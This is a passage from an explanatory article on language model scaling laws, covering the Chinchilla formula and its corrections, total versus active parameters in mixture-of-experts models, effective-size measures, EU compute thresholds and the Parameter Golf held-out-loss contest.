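| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Imagined small model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |

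These figures are illustrations, calculated as if every model had been trained and scored on MassiveText. They are also extrapolations, since no run used to fit the formula had more than about 16 billion parameters or 500 billion tokens. The last row is the least certain, because it assumes 30 times as much text as the longest of those runs.

According to the formula, adding parameters to the three largest models would have lowered their loss only slightly. Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but its predicted loss is only 0.01 nats lower. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.94, about the same as Chinchilla's.

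The formula also accounts for Gopher's departure from the power law. For models trained on 300 billion tokens, a straight line on a logarithmic graph through the formula's predictions at 417 million and 7.1 billion parameters reaches a loss of 1.79 at Gopher's 280 billion. The formula itself gives 1.99, because a shortage of data had replaced size as the main limit by that point.

The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is about 0.06 nats, or 3% of the total loss. It is about 19% of the reducible loss, which seems more consistent with Chinchilla's gain of nearly 8 percentage points on MMLU.

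### Errors in the published fit

The published formula contained errors that matter when using it to compare models. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reconstructed 245 of the original data points from a graph that showed each point's loss by color. They noticed that the formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the other two methods implied about 20. The formula's confidence interval for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also so narrow that they estimated it would have required some 600,000 training runs.

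They found two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best solution, because they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. One of the lead authors confirmed the second mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit is

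L = 1.82 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366

It brings the recommended ratio back to about 20 tokens per parameter, so the advice behind Chinchilla survives. The comparison between models changes more:

| Model | Published formula | Refitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Imagined small model | 1.95 | 2.02 |

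With the refitted constants, Chinchilla still has the lowest loss, but its lead over Gopher shrinks by more than half. The imagined small model drops from second place to last. An infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.95, slightly lower than Chinchilla's.

The refit is probably the better guide, but it also has weaknesses. Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss from the graph only to within about 0.01. They also left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were far higher than the formula predicts. Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on only slightly more, 0.5 tokens per parameter, so its predicted loss may be too low.

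More recent work gives further reason to distrust the formula far from the data it was fitted to. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that formulas fitted at a single ratio of tokens to parameters predict poorly at other ratios. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs covered a range of ratios, but the imagined small model has 1,875 tokens per parameter. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and data interact instead of contributing separately. On one collection of training runs, the Chinchilla form had more than twice the error of this new formula when predicting the loss of models trained on more tokens.

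### Why the earlier advice favored size

Hoffmann and colleagues thought that the learning rate schedule had distorted Kaplan and colleagues' results. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model does best if the decline ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended at that point.

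Two papers from 2024 found that this was not the main reason. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts while studying mostly small models. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has 5.7 million in total, and one with 100 million has 122 million. The second model is therefore 100 times larger when embeddings are left out, but only about 21 times larger when they are included. As a result, the best model size appears to grow much faster with compute when embeddings are left out.

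Pearce and Song then used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used and, like them, left embeddings out of the parameter count. The exponent for model size came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

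Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old result with real training runs and then changed the setup one step at a time. On one collection of web text, the exponent fell as follows:

| Setup | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also counting the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.71 |
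| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning other settings to each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understated the total by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues also used the same warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero, for every model. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, and some small models reached their best trade-off between loss and compute before it ended. These small models therefore seemed to need more text than they did, so the need for text appeared to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

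Matching the learning-rate schedule made little difference, and the exponent reached 0.50 without any decline in the learning rate. Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much of the error came from the choice of which parameters to count, perhaps partly because they started from different exponents. Pearce and Song set out to explain the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted for batch size (the amount of text processed in each training step), while Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88. In both accounts, though, this seemingly harmless choice helped lead laboratories to build models that were too large for their training data.

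### Training small models past the optimum

Compute-optimal training gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is a good rule only for that purpose. The rule does not account for the compute needed to run the finished model. At two operations per parameter per token, a dense model with 70 billion parameters needs nearly nine times as much compute per token as one with 8 billion. This gives developers a reason to overtrain, by training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends.

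By the six-operations rule, training the imagined 8-billion-parameter model would take 7.2 × 10²³ operations, compared with 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. But it would use fewer operations for each token it processes for users, so its total would fall below Chinchilla's after about 1.1 trillion of those tokens. This assumes that the two models are equally good, which is nearly true under the published formula but less so under the refit.

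Erdil (2024) argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for Epoch AI, that such costs had reversed the growth of the leading models. He put the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters. From the prices and speeds at which companies offered their models, he estimated about 200 billion for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He said the figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, and both estimates depend on guesses about profit margins. His evidence from models with published weights is firmer. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both had better overall benchmark results than the original GPT-4.

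The move to Chinchilla's advice explains only part of the reversal. Erdil also pointed to rapidly growing demand after ChatGPT, which made running costs more important, and to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Models that write out long chains of reasoning make running costs matter even more, because they generate many more tokens for each answer. Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

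That forecast is hard to check when developers keep their parameter counts private. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) cites an estimate by the analyst firm Omdia that the parameter counts of leading models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after rising more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Any such estimate depends heavily on guesses about the undisclosed counts.

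Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU in March 2022 with 70 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters had scored above 60%, about an 18-fold reduction in size. A popular comparison reported by Scientific American exaggerates this to 142-fold by giving 540 billion parameters as the size of the smallest model to score above 60% in 2022.

### What parameter count still predicts

Parameter count is still useful for comparing models trained on the same data with the same recipe, since the larger model usually has a lower loss. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that, across 117 models trained on computer code, validation loss fell steadily as parameter count rose, at every amount of training data tested. Chinchilla overtook Gopher because its developers changed the amount of data as well as the size.

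Parameter count also determines how much memory a model needs. Smith and colleagues calculated that training takes about 20 bytes per parameter to hold the weights and the optimizer's working values. That comes to over 10 terabytes for Megatron-Turing NLG, so they had to spread each copy over 280 processors. Running a model takes less memory, but at two bytes per weight, Gopher's weights still take 560 gigabytes and Chinchilla's take 140. In a dense model, parameter count also determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

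## Mixture-of-experts models and the meaning of a parameter count

In a dense model, every weight is used to predict every token, so the parameter count describes both how much the model stores and how much computation it does per token. A mixture-of-experts model stores many weights but uses only a few percent of them for each token. It therefore has two parameter counts, total and active, which can differ by a factor of thirty. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, call the design standard in state-of-the-art systems.

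### How a token reaches its experts

A layer of an ordinary transformer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In the standard layout the feed-forward network holds about two-thirds of the layer's weights. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with several networks of the same shape, called experts, and adds a small router that chooses between them. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, describe what happens to each token:

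1. The router multiplies the token's internal representation by a matrix of its own, which gives one score per expert.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
3. The layer selects the k experts with the highest weights, and only these process the token.
4. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a layer has eight experts with 100 million parameters each and another 50 million parameters in attention and the router, which sends each token to two experts (k = 2). The layer stores 850 million parameters and uses 250 million for each token. The next token may go to a different pair of experts, so all 850 million have to be available, and a long passage will probably use nearly all of them. The total count determines memory, while the active count determines arithmetic per token. The six-operations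 rule for training compute still works if N is the active count.

An expert that receives no tokens learns nothing, so Fedus and colleagues added a term to the training loss that is lowest when tokens are spread evenly. They also limited how many tokens an expert could take from each batch. Tokens over the limit, typically fewer than 1%, skipped the expert.

### From Switch Transformer to current models

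Fedus and colleagues at Google designed Switch Transformer to maximize the parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues had found that larger models predict text better, and the Google team wanted to know whether extra parameters would help even if the arithmetic per token stayed the same. They sent each token to a single expert. Their largest model, Switch-C, had 2,048 experts in every layer and 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3.

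*Switch Transformers* compares its models with T5, an older family of dense models, after 500,000 training steps. It reports loss in nats per token on web text, but the models were filling in missing tokens instead of predicting the next one, so their losses cannot be compared with GPT-3's.

| Model | Type | Total parameters | Operations per sequence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | dense | 0.2 billion | 0.12 trillion | 1.556 |
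| Switch-Base | experts | 7 billion | 0.12 trillion | 1.306 |
| T5-Large | dense | 0.7 billion | 0.43 trillion | 1.350 |
| Switch-Large | experts | 26 billion | 0.43 trillion | 1.177 |
| T5-XXL | dense | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | experts | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.008 |
| Switch-C | experts | 1,571 billion | 0.89 trillion | 1.043 |

Extra parameters helped, since the Switch model had the lower loss in each pair with equal arithmetic. But ranking these models by total parameter count puts several in the wrong order. Switch-Large has more than twice as many parameters as T5-XXL and a higher loss. Switch-C has four times as many as Switch-XXL and a slightly higher loss, probably because it does only about a seventh of the arithmetic. Arithmetic per token is no better as a single measure, because it is the same for both models in each pair even though their losses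 differ.

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, now usually publish both counts:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
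| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 5.4% |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |

The two DeepSeek-V4 rows come from the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the A.X K2 row from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the figures for its own model and for MiniMax-M3. The figures for the other three models are second-hand. Those for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 come from *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose later versions cover models from 2026, and those for Kimi K3 come from a reference to its technical report in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

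The models rank differently by total parameters than by active parameters. Kimi K2 is 45% larger than A.X K2 in total parameters but slightly smaller in active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a third as many for each token.

Neither total nor active parameter count reliably ranks the models by ability. On GDPval-AA, a rating of performance on work tasks, *K2-Horizon* reports 1,441 points for its own model, which has 375 billion parameters in total. Two open models scored lower despite having more total and active parameters. One, with 975 billion in total, got 1,234 points, and the other, with 550 billion, got 1,162. The best open model in the comparison got 1,498 points with 753 billion parameters in total and 40 billion active. K2-Horizon's developers chose the comparison, but even without their model, the scores do not follow either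 count.

### Raising the count without improving the model

Someone with the weights of a mixture-of-experts model can nearly double its parameter count, without further training, by copying its experts. Suppose the router gives expert A a weight of 0.6 and the layer runs only A, so that its output is 0.6 × A. Copying every expert along with its row in the router's matrix gives A and its copy the same score. Because the weights must still sum to 1, softmax then gives each of them 0.3. If the layer runs both, its output is 0.3 × A + 0.3 × A, which is still 0.6 × A. Later layers therefore receive the same inputs, and the model's predictions and loss don't change.

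Running both twins doubles the number of active expert parameters too. To avoid this, the layer can run either twin alone, with the weights in the expert's final matrix doubled. Its output is then 0.3 × 2A, which is again 0.6 × A. (This assumes that no expert reaches its token limit.)

The attention weights and embeddings don't need to be copied, so the total slightly less than doubles. In Switch-C, the shortfall would be tiny because the experts account for almost all of the 1.57 trillion parameters, with 2,048 experts in each of 30 layers and about 25.6 million weights in each expert. The copied model would have about 3.1 trillion parameters and the same loss of 1.043. Exact copies would be easy to find in a model with published weights. If training continued and the copies diverged, the redundancy would be harder to detect, though some of the extra weights might by then be useful.

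A less artificial way to raise the count is to add rows to the embedding table for tokens that never occur, which changes nothing else. A table with a row for every *pair* of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have about 2.5 billion rows and, at GPT-2's width of 1,600 numbers per row, about 4 trillion parameters. Such a table might help slightly with common pairs, but most pairs would never appear in training, so most rows would hold random numbers.

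Repeating layers has the opposite effect, adding computation without adding parameters. A model that passes text through the same 12 layers twice does as much computation as a 24-layer model but has only the parameters of a 12-layer one. This is why Kaplan and colleagues' recurrent transformers compared better with standard transformers by parameter count than by compute. Storing the repeated layers as two separate copies would double their parameter count without changing the model's predictions.

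Parameters also don't all hold the same amount of information. A weight stored in 16 bits can take up to 65,536 values, and one stored in 4 bits can take up to 16. DeepSeek uses a 4-bit format for the expert weights in its V4 models. Gopher's 280 billion weights take up 560 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the same space would hold 1.12 trillion weights at 4 bits each. A limit on file size, like the one in the Parameter Golf contest, avoids this problem because it is set in bytes.

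### Converting to the size of a dense model

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, proposed replacing the two counts with a single number, the size of the dense model that would have the same loss. They trained 168 models, using six sizes of underlying dense model, 2 to 512 experts and three routing methods. Each model processed 130 billion tokens. One routing method involved no learning. It divided the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and used the remainder to pick the expert, and it still lowered the loss.

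Their formula for the loss is

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c (log N)(log Ê) + d

where N is the number of parameters that each token uses and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off when there are very many. The other letters are fitted constants. Because c is positive, experts help less as N grows. Setting this loss equal to that of a dense model, and solving for the dense model's size, gives the effective parameter count. With the constants for their best routing method and 128 experts, it comes to roughly:

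| Active parameters | Total parameters | Effective parameters | Effective ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.43 billion | 90 million | 9 |
| 100 million | 4.3 billion | 580 million | 6 |
| 1 billion | 43 billion | 3.8 billion | 4 |
| 10 billion | 430 billion | 24 billion | 2.4 |

The totals assume the standard layout, with experts in every other layer, which the trained models also used. The last row extrapolates beyond the sizes of those models. In each row, the effective count is much closer to the active count than to the total. For example, the model with 43 billion total parameters is equivalent to a dense model with about 4 billion.

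According to the formula, routing stops helping at 937 billion active parameters with the best method and at about 85 billion with the other two. These limits apply only to models trained on 130 billion tokens, and Clark and colleagues expected them to rise with more training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 250 times as much text, so the table is a poor guide to its effective size.

Tian et al. tested the idea directly at a larger scale in *Towards Greater Leverage*, training a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. They report that the mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one with less than a seventh of the compute, which gives it an effective size of about seven times its active parameter count. That ratio is higher than Clark and colleagues' formula suggests for a model with 128 experts,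 perhaps because of longer training or improvements in design.

The formula takes the number of experts as an input and assumes that training made each of them useful, so copying experts inflates the result. For a model with 1 billion active parameters and 64 experts, it gives 3.1 billion effective parameters. Copying every expert raises this to 3.8 billion, although the loss does not change. An effective count avoids this problem only if it is calculated from the model's measured loss, in which case it is the loss expressed in another unit.

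### What extra inactive parameters buy

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) held training compute fixed and varied sparsity, the share of experts that a token does not use. As sparsity rose, the lowest achievable loss fell, and the best model for the compute budget had more total parameters but fewer active per token. A model that uses fewer parameters per token needs less compute for each one, so it can train on more text with the same compute, while the larger total gives it more room to store what it learns. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at five compute budgets in a separate set of training runs.

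Two developers with equal budgets can each choose the best size for their design and still have very different parameter counts. A developer who moves to a sparser design might truthfully describe the new model as either larger or smaller than the old one.

When Abnar and colleagues also fixed the total number of parameters, as a limit on memory would, the loss fell and then rose as sparsity increased. A small model with too few active parameters does too little computation on each token. For large enough models, the best sparsity approached 100%.

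Sparse models also did worse on reading comprehension than their loss would suggest. When two models had equal loss, the sparser one tended to score lower. For language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, loss predicted scores equally well at every level of sparsity. Abnar and colleagues suspected that the smaller amount of arithmetic per token caused the difference in reading comprehension, but said this needed more analysis. Fedus and colleagues had seen something similar on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, where Switch-C scored 87.7 and Switch-XXL 89.6 despite similar losses.

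Total parameters seem to matter most for remembering facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from the well known to the very obscure. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. The *DeepSeek-V4* report fits this pattern. V4-Flash did worse than V4-Pro on knowledge tests, which DeepSeek attributed to V4-Flash's smaller size, but came close on reasoning when it could generate more tokens before answering.

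### The densing law

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used a similar conversion to measure progress over time. They rated each model by the size of the reference model that would get the same test scores, then divided that effective size by the model's actual size to get its "capability density". A model with 4 billion parameters and a density of 3 does as well as a reference model with 12 billion.

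Xiao and colleagues calculate effective size using two fitted curves. The first relates loss to parameter count and training tokens, and they fitted it to small reference models they had trained, with 5 million to 800 million parameters. They measured the loss on worked answers to test questions, given the question, with reasoning steps written by GPT-4o. The second curve relates that loss to test scores. It is S-shaped because scores start near chance and level off near the maximum. The small reference models mostly scored at chance, so they fitted this curve to stronger models. To rate a new model, they convert its test score to a loss using the second curve, then use the first to find how many parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach that loss.

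They applied this to 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The published version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. That version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, or about elevenfold growth a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

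Small models have probably improved a great deal, but the rate is much less certain. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers had tuned their models to the tests and that test questions may have leaked into training data. Either would raise a model's density without making it better at anything else. They also extrapolate their first curve a long way, using reference models with fewer than 1 billion parameters to rate models with billions. The result depends on the choice of reference family too. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measured the loss of 77 public models on the same text, needed a separate curve of loss against size for each family.

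A larger problem is that overtraining raises a model's density. The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, but Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data, so much of the gain per parameter may have come from using more training compute on each parameter. For mixture-of-experts models, density also depends on whether it is calculated with total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's density would be 33 times higher with active parameters. Xiao and colleagues suggest basing future versions of the measure on the amount of computation needed to produce an answer.

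The trend disappears for obscure facts. Li compared 96 open models with known release dates and found that newer models did no better on such facts than older ones of the same size. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and criticized much of it, but this result held under every variation they tried. They pointed out that it does not refute the densing law in general, because the law is about tests of skills such as programming, where models of a given size have clearly improved. Better training can teach a skill with fewer weights, but each unrelated fact has to be stored, and such facts are hard to compress.

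### Undisclosed sizes and legal thresholds

OpenAI gave GPT-3's size in the abstract of its paper, but did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in March 2023. A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said there was too much focus on parameter count, and compared it to chip makers' race for higher clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. A chip with a lower clock speed takes fewer steps per second, but can still be faster if it does more in each step. The comparison is fair, though secrecy about size also helps a company protect its designs from competitors. *K2-Horizon*'s table of recent models has dashes for the total and active parameters of the three closed models.

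Outside estimates of these sizes vary widely. Li fitted a line relating factual scores to size in open models, and used it to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence found that Li's program had replaced negative scores with zero on each level of difficulty, although his paper said otherwise. Wrong answers lost points, so this hid how often small models gave them. Restoring the negative scores lowered the score of models with under 1 billion parameters from about 0.05 to −0.39, and that of models with over 500 billion from 0.57 to 0.51. A given difference in score now corresponded to a much smaller difference in size. After they also removed 131 ambiguous or wrongly marked questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They took the gap between the two estimates as evidence against the method's reliability and did not claim to have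 found the true size.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives parameter count a minor role. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, say that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as having significant generality. Annex XIII lists parameter count among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, alongside training data, compute, test results and number of users. Developers must also record it in technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, but the Act does not require them to publish it.

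The thresholds that regulators can apply directly are measured in compute. Article 51 presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is much harder to meet than the recital's billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/800 of the Commission's threshold.

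Training compute is harder to inflate than parameter count, since copying experts after training adds parameters but almost no compute. But calculating it for a mixture-of-experts model still requires the right parameter count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed 33 trillion tokens in its main training run. With its 49 billion active parameters, the six-operations rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold for systemic risk. This estimate leaves out later training and some of the computation for long contexts. Using the total of 1.6 trillion parameters instead would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, more than thirty times the threshold.

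## Lowering held-out loss without a better model: leaked test text and the Parameter Golf contest

Copying a model's experts raises its parameter count but leaves its loss unchanged, so loss is harder to manipulate than parameter count. But loss can still fall without any improvement in the model. The training data may include the test text, an evaluator may choose a more favorable way to score the text, or a faulty program may average numbers that are not valid probabilities. In spring 2026, OpenAI held an open contest on held-out loss called Parameter Golf, and participants encountered all of these problems within six weeks.

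### Test text in the training data

Web collections are so large that they often include the texts researchers use for testing, a problem known as contamination. Brown and colleagues left five standard prediction tests out of their results for GPT-3 because the training data contained all of four Wikipedia-related tests and much of the fifth, the One Billion Word benchmark, a collection of news text.

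A model that has seen a passage before can predict some of it from memory. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 nats per token on new text but 0.5 on passages it has memorized. If those passages make up 5% of the test, the measured loss is 1.925. Under Kaplan and colleagues' parameter law, achieving the same reduction without leaked text would take a model about 65% larger. Larger models can also memorize more, so the same leak may lower their loss more and exaggerate the benefit of size.

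Searching the training data for test passages and removing them only partly solves the problem. Brown and colleagues tried this, but a bug left some of the overlaps in, and retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much. Even a program that works as intended usually looks for long runs of identical words, so it finds a copied article but misses a translation, a paraphrase or another newspaper's report of the same event. A model that trained on one report of a trial will find the names and the verdict easier to predict in a second report, and those are the tokens that would otherwise add the most to its loss. A stricter search catches more of these near-duplicates, but it also removes documents that share only a license notice or a famous quotation with the test text.

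Evaluators can instead delete the leaked passages from the test. That changes what the test measures, because passages copied all over the web are probably not typical of the rest.

### Training on text that resembles the test

Developers can also lower a loss legitimately by choosing training text that resembles the test text, but the improvement may not extend to other kinds of text. Suppose two developers train identical networks on the same number of tokens. One uses a broad mixture, and the other takes half of its text from encyclopedias. The second model will probably have a lower loss on new encyclopedia articles but be worse at computer code and conversation. Its lower loss is therefore not evidence that it is a better language model in general.

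Testing on many kinds of text makes this harder to exploit. *Paloma* reports the loss on each of more than 500 domains, such as individual websites and discussion forums. Its comparison models, with 1 billion parameters each, were trained on different collections after documents that shared paragraphs with the test were removed. The models trained only on Common Crawl predicted some domains much less well than others, which an average over a general web sample could hide.

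Another remedy is to test models on text that people wrote after the training data was collected. No developer can have trained on it, though new pages often repeat old ones. The comparison is fair only if every model is tested on the same text and all their training data was collected before it appeared, because more recent data will include more of the names and events in the text. Losses from different months are not comparable, since one month's text may be easier to predict. Once the text is online, later models can also train on it. A laboratory can avoid that by keeping the text private, as OpenAI did when it measured GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, but then nobody outside can check the result.

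### The rules of Parameter Golf

Contests on held-out loss usually fix some of the resources that affect it. But the NanoGPT speedrun, which the programmer Keller Jordan started in 2024, fixes the loss itself. Participants train a small language model until its loss on held-out web text reaches 3.28 nats per token, a perplexity of about 27, and the fastest run wins. Anything that lowers the measured loss therefore shortens the run, whether or not it improves the model.

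In the Parameter Golf contest, OpenAI limited each entry to 16 megabytes for the weights and training code together, and to ten minutes of training on eight H100s, Nvidia processors designed for AI. Sixteen megabytes is less than 1% of the space the largest GPT-2's weights take up at 16 bits each. Participants competed on loss, measured in bits per byte. Everyone used the same training and test text from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, so nobody could gain by finding more suitable data.

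OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants. OpenAI's baseline, a simple starting model, scored 1.2244. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyzes the contest's public record from March 18 to April 30. By the end of that period, the best verified score was 1.058. The next day OpenAI accepted an entry that scored about 1.057, roughly 14% below the baseline. The permitted hardware, data and training time did not change during the contest.

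In *Parameter Golf*, the blogger leon2k2k2k compared the baseline with a later model scoring 1.06. Neither could multiply 15 by 13, but the later model wrote better text. Given the same opening about an estate with canceled insurance, the baseline soon began repeating one letter, while the later model wrote about the estate's creditors, who needed to work out a payment.

### Where the gains came from

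Progress was fastest in the first five days:

| Dates | Best verified score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 18–23 | 1.224 to 1.12 | more context during scoring, fewer bits per weight, averaged weights |
| March 23–April 22 | 1.12 to 1.064 | larger vocabulary, repeated layers, better compression, learning from text already scored |
| April 23–30 | 1.064 to 1.058 | refined versions of this learning, correction of rounding errors |

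One large early gain came entirely from a change in how participants scored the text. The baseline split the test into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the average token had only about 512 tokens of context. Participants instead moved a 1,024-token window forward 64 tokens at a time and scored only the newest 64, each of which had at least 960 tokens of context. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that this lowered the same model's score by 0.032 but required running it 16 times as often.

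That is almost a fifth of the whole improvement. If the baseline had used the same window, it would have started at about 1.19, and the contest's total reduction would have been about 11%. The sliding window is legitimate because it uses only earlier text, but comparing a model scored this way with one scored in blocks is unfair. Participants were still finding errors in the scoring program in the last week. One correction to how the program handled the beginnings of documents lowered scores without any change to the models.

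Compression let participants fit a larger network into a file of the same size. The baseline stored its weights in 8 bits each, and switching to 6 bits freed about 4 megabytes. Participants used the space for wider feed-forward networks and two extra layers, for a total of eleven. Rounding weights to fewer bits makes a model's predictions slightly worse, so participants also trained the networks to tolerate the rounding. A later method, GPTQ, rounds the weights in a layer a few at a time and adjusts the rest to compensate. In *Return to the Competition*, the consultant Maio found that GPTQ cut the loss added by rounding from 0.0075 to 0.0044 bits per byte in his entry.

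Other gains came from how the models were built and trained. Many participants used a running average of the weights instead of their final values, which fluctuate from step to step. Later record-holders ran layers 3 to 5 three times each, so a model that stored eleven layers applied 17. The extra passes slowed each training step, so participants switched them on only after 35% of the training time. Participants also raised the vocabulary from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, which lengthened the average token from about 2.4 bytes to 3.7. If the model had predicted the longer tokens as well as the shorter ones, its score would have fallen by 35%. The actual gain was much smaller because each longer token is harder to predict.

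Some of the differences between entries came from the speed of the machine rather than from ideas. Maio rented supposedly identical machines in several countries and found that one took 216 milliseconds for a training step and another took 91. In ten minutes, the faster machine processed 2.4 times as much text. OpenAI independently reproduced the entries on its official record leaderboard, but not most of the scores that participants reported.

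The contribution of each technique is much harder to measure. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average score of submissions that used a technique with the average of those that did not. The average was better by 0.130 with 6-bit weights, by 0.123 with weight averaging, and by between 0.081 and 0.119 with three other early techniques. Those five figures add up to 0.558, more than three times the improvement in the entire contest. The total is too large because, as Paudel and Sheshappanavar explain, a technique that arrived late appears mostly in entries that already had all the earlier improvements, so its figure includes their effect too.

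They therefore repeated the comparison among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10. Almost every apparent gain shrank to around zero or turned slightly negative. Nearly all the strong entries used the most common techniques, leaving few entries without them for comparison, so this doesn't show that the techniques were useless. The clearest exception was blending the network's predictions with counts of word sequences, which kept an advantage of 0.080. This is surprising because many of the scores from entries that used such counts were invalid.

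### What makes a score valid

The contest began without complete rules about scoring. In leon2k2k2k's account, participants settled on four conditions partway through:

1. The probability given to a token depends only on the text before it.
2. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1.
3. A program that learns from the test text scores each passage before learning from it.
4. The program scores each token once.

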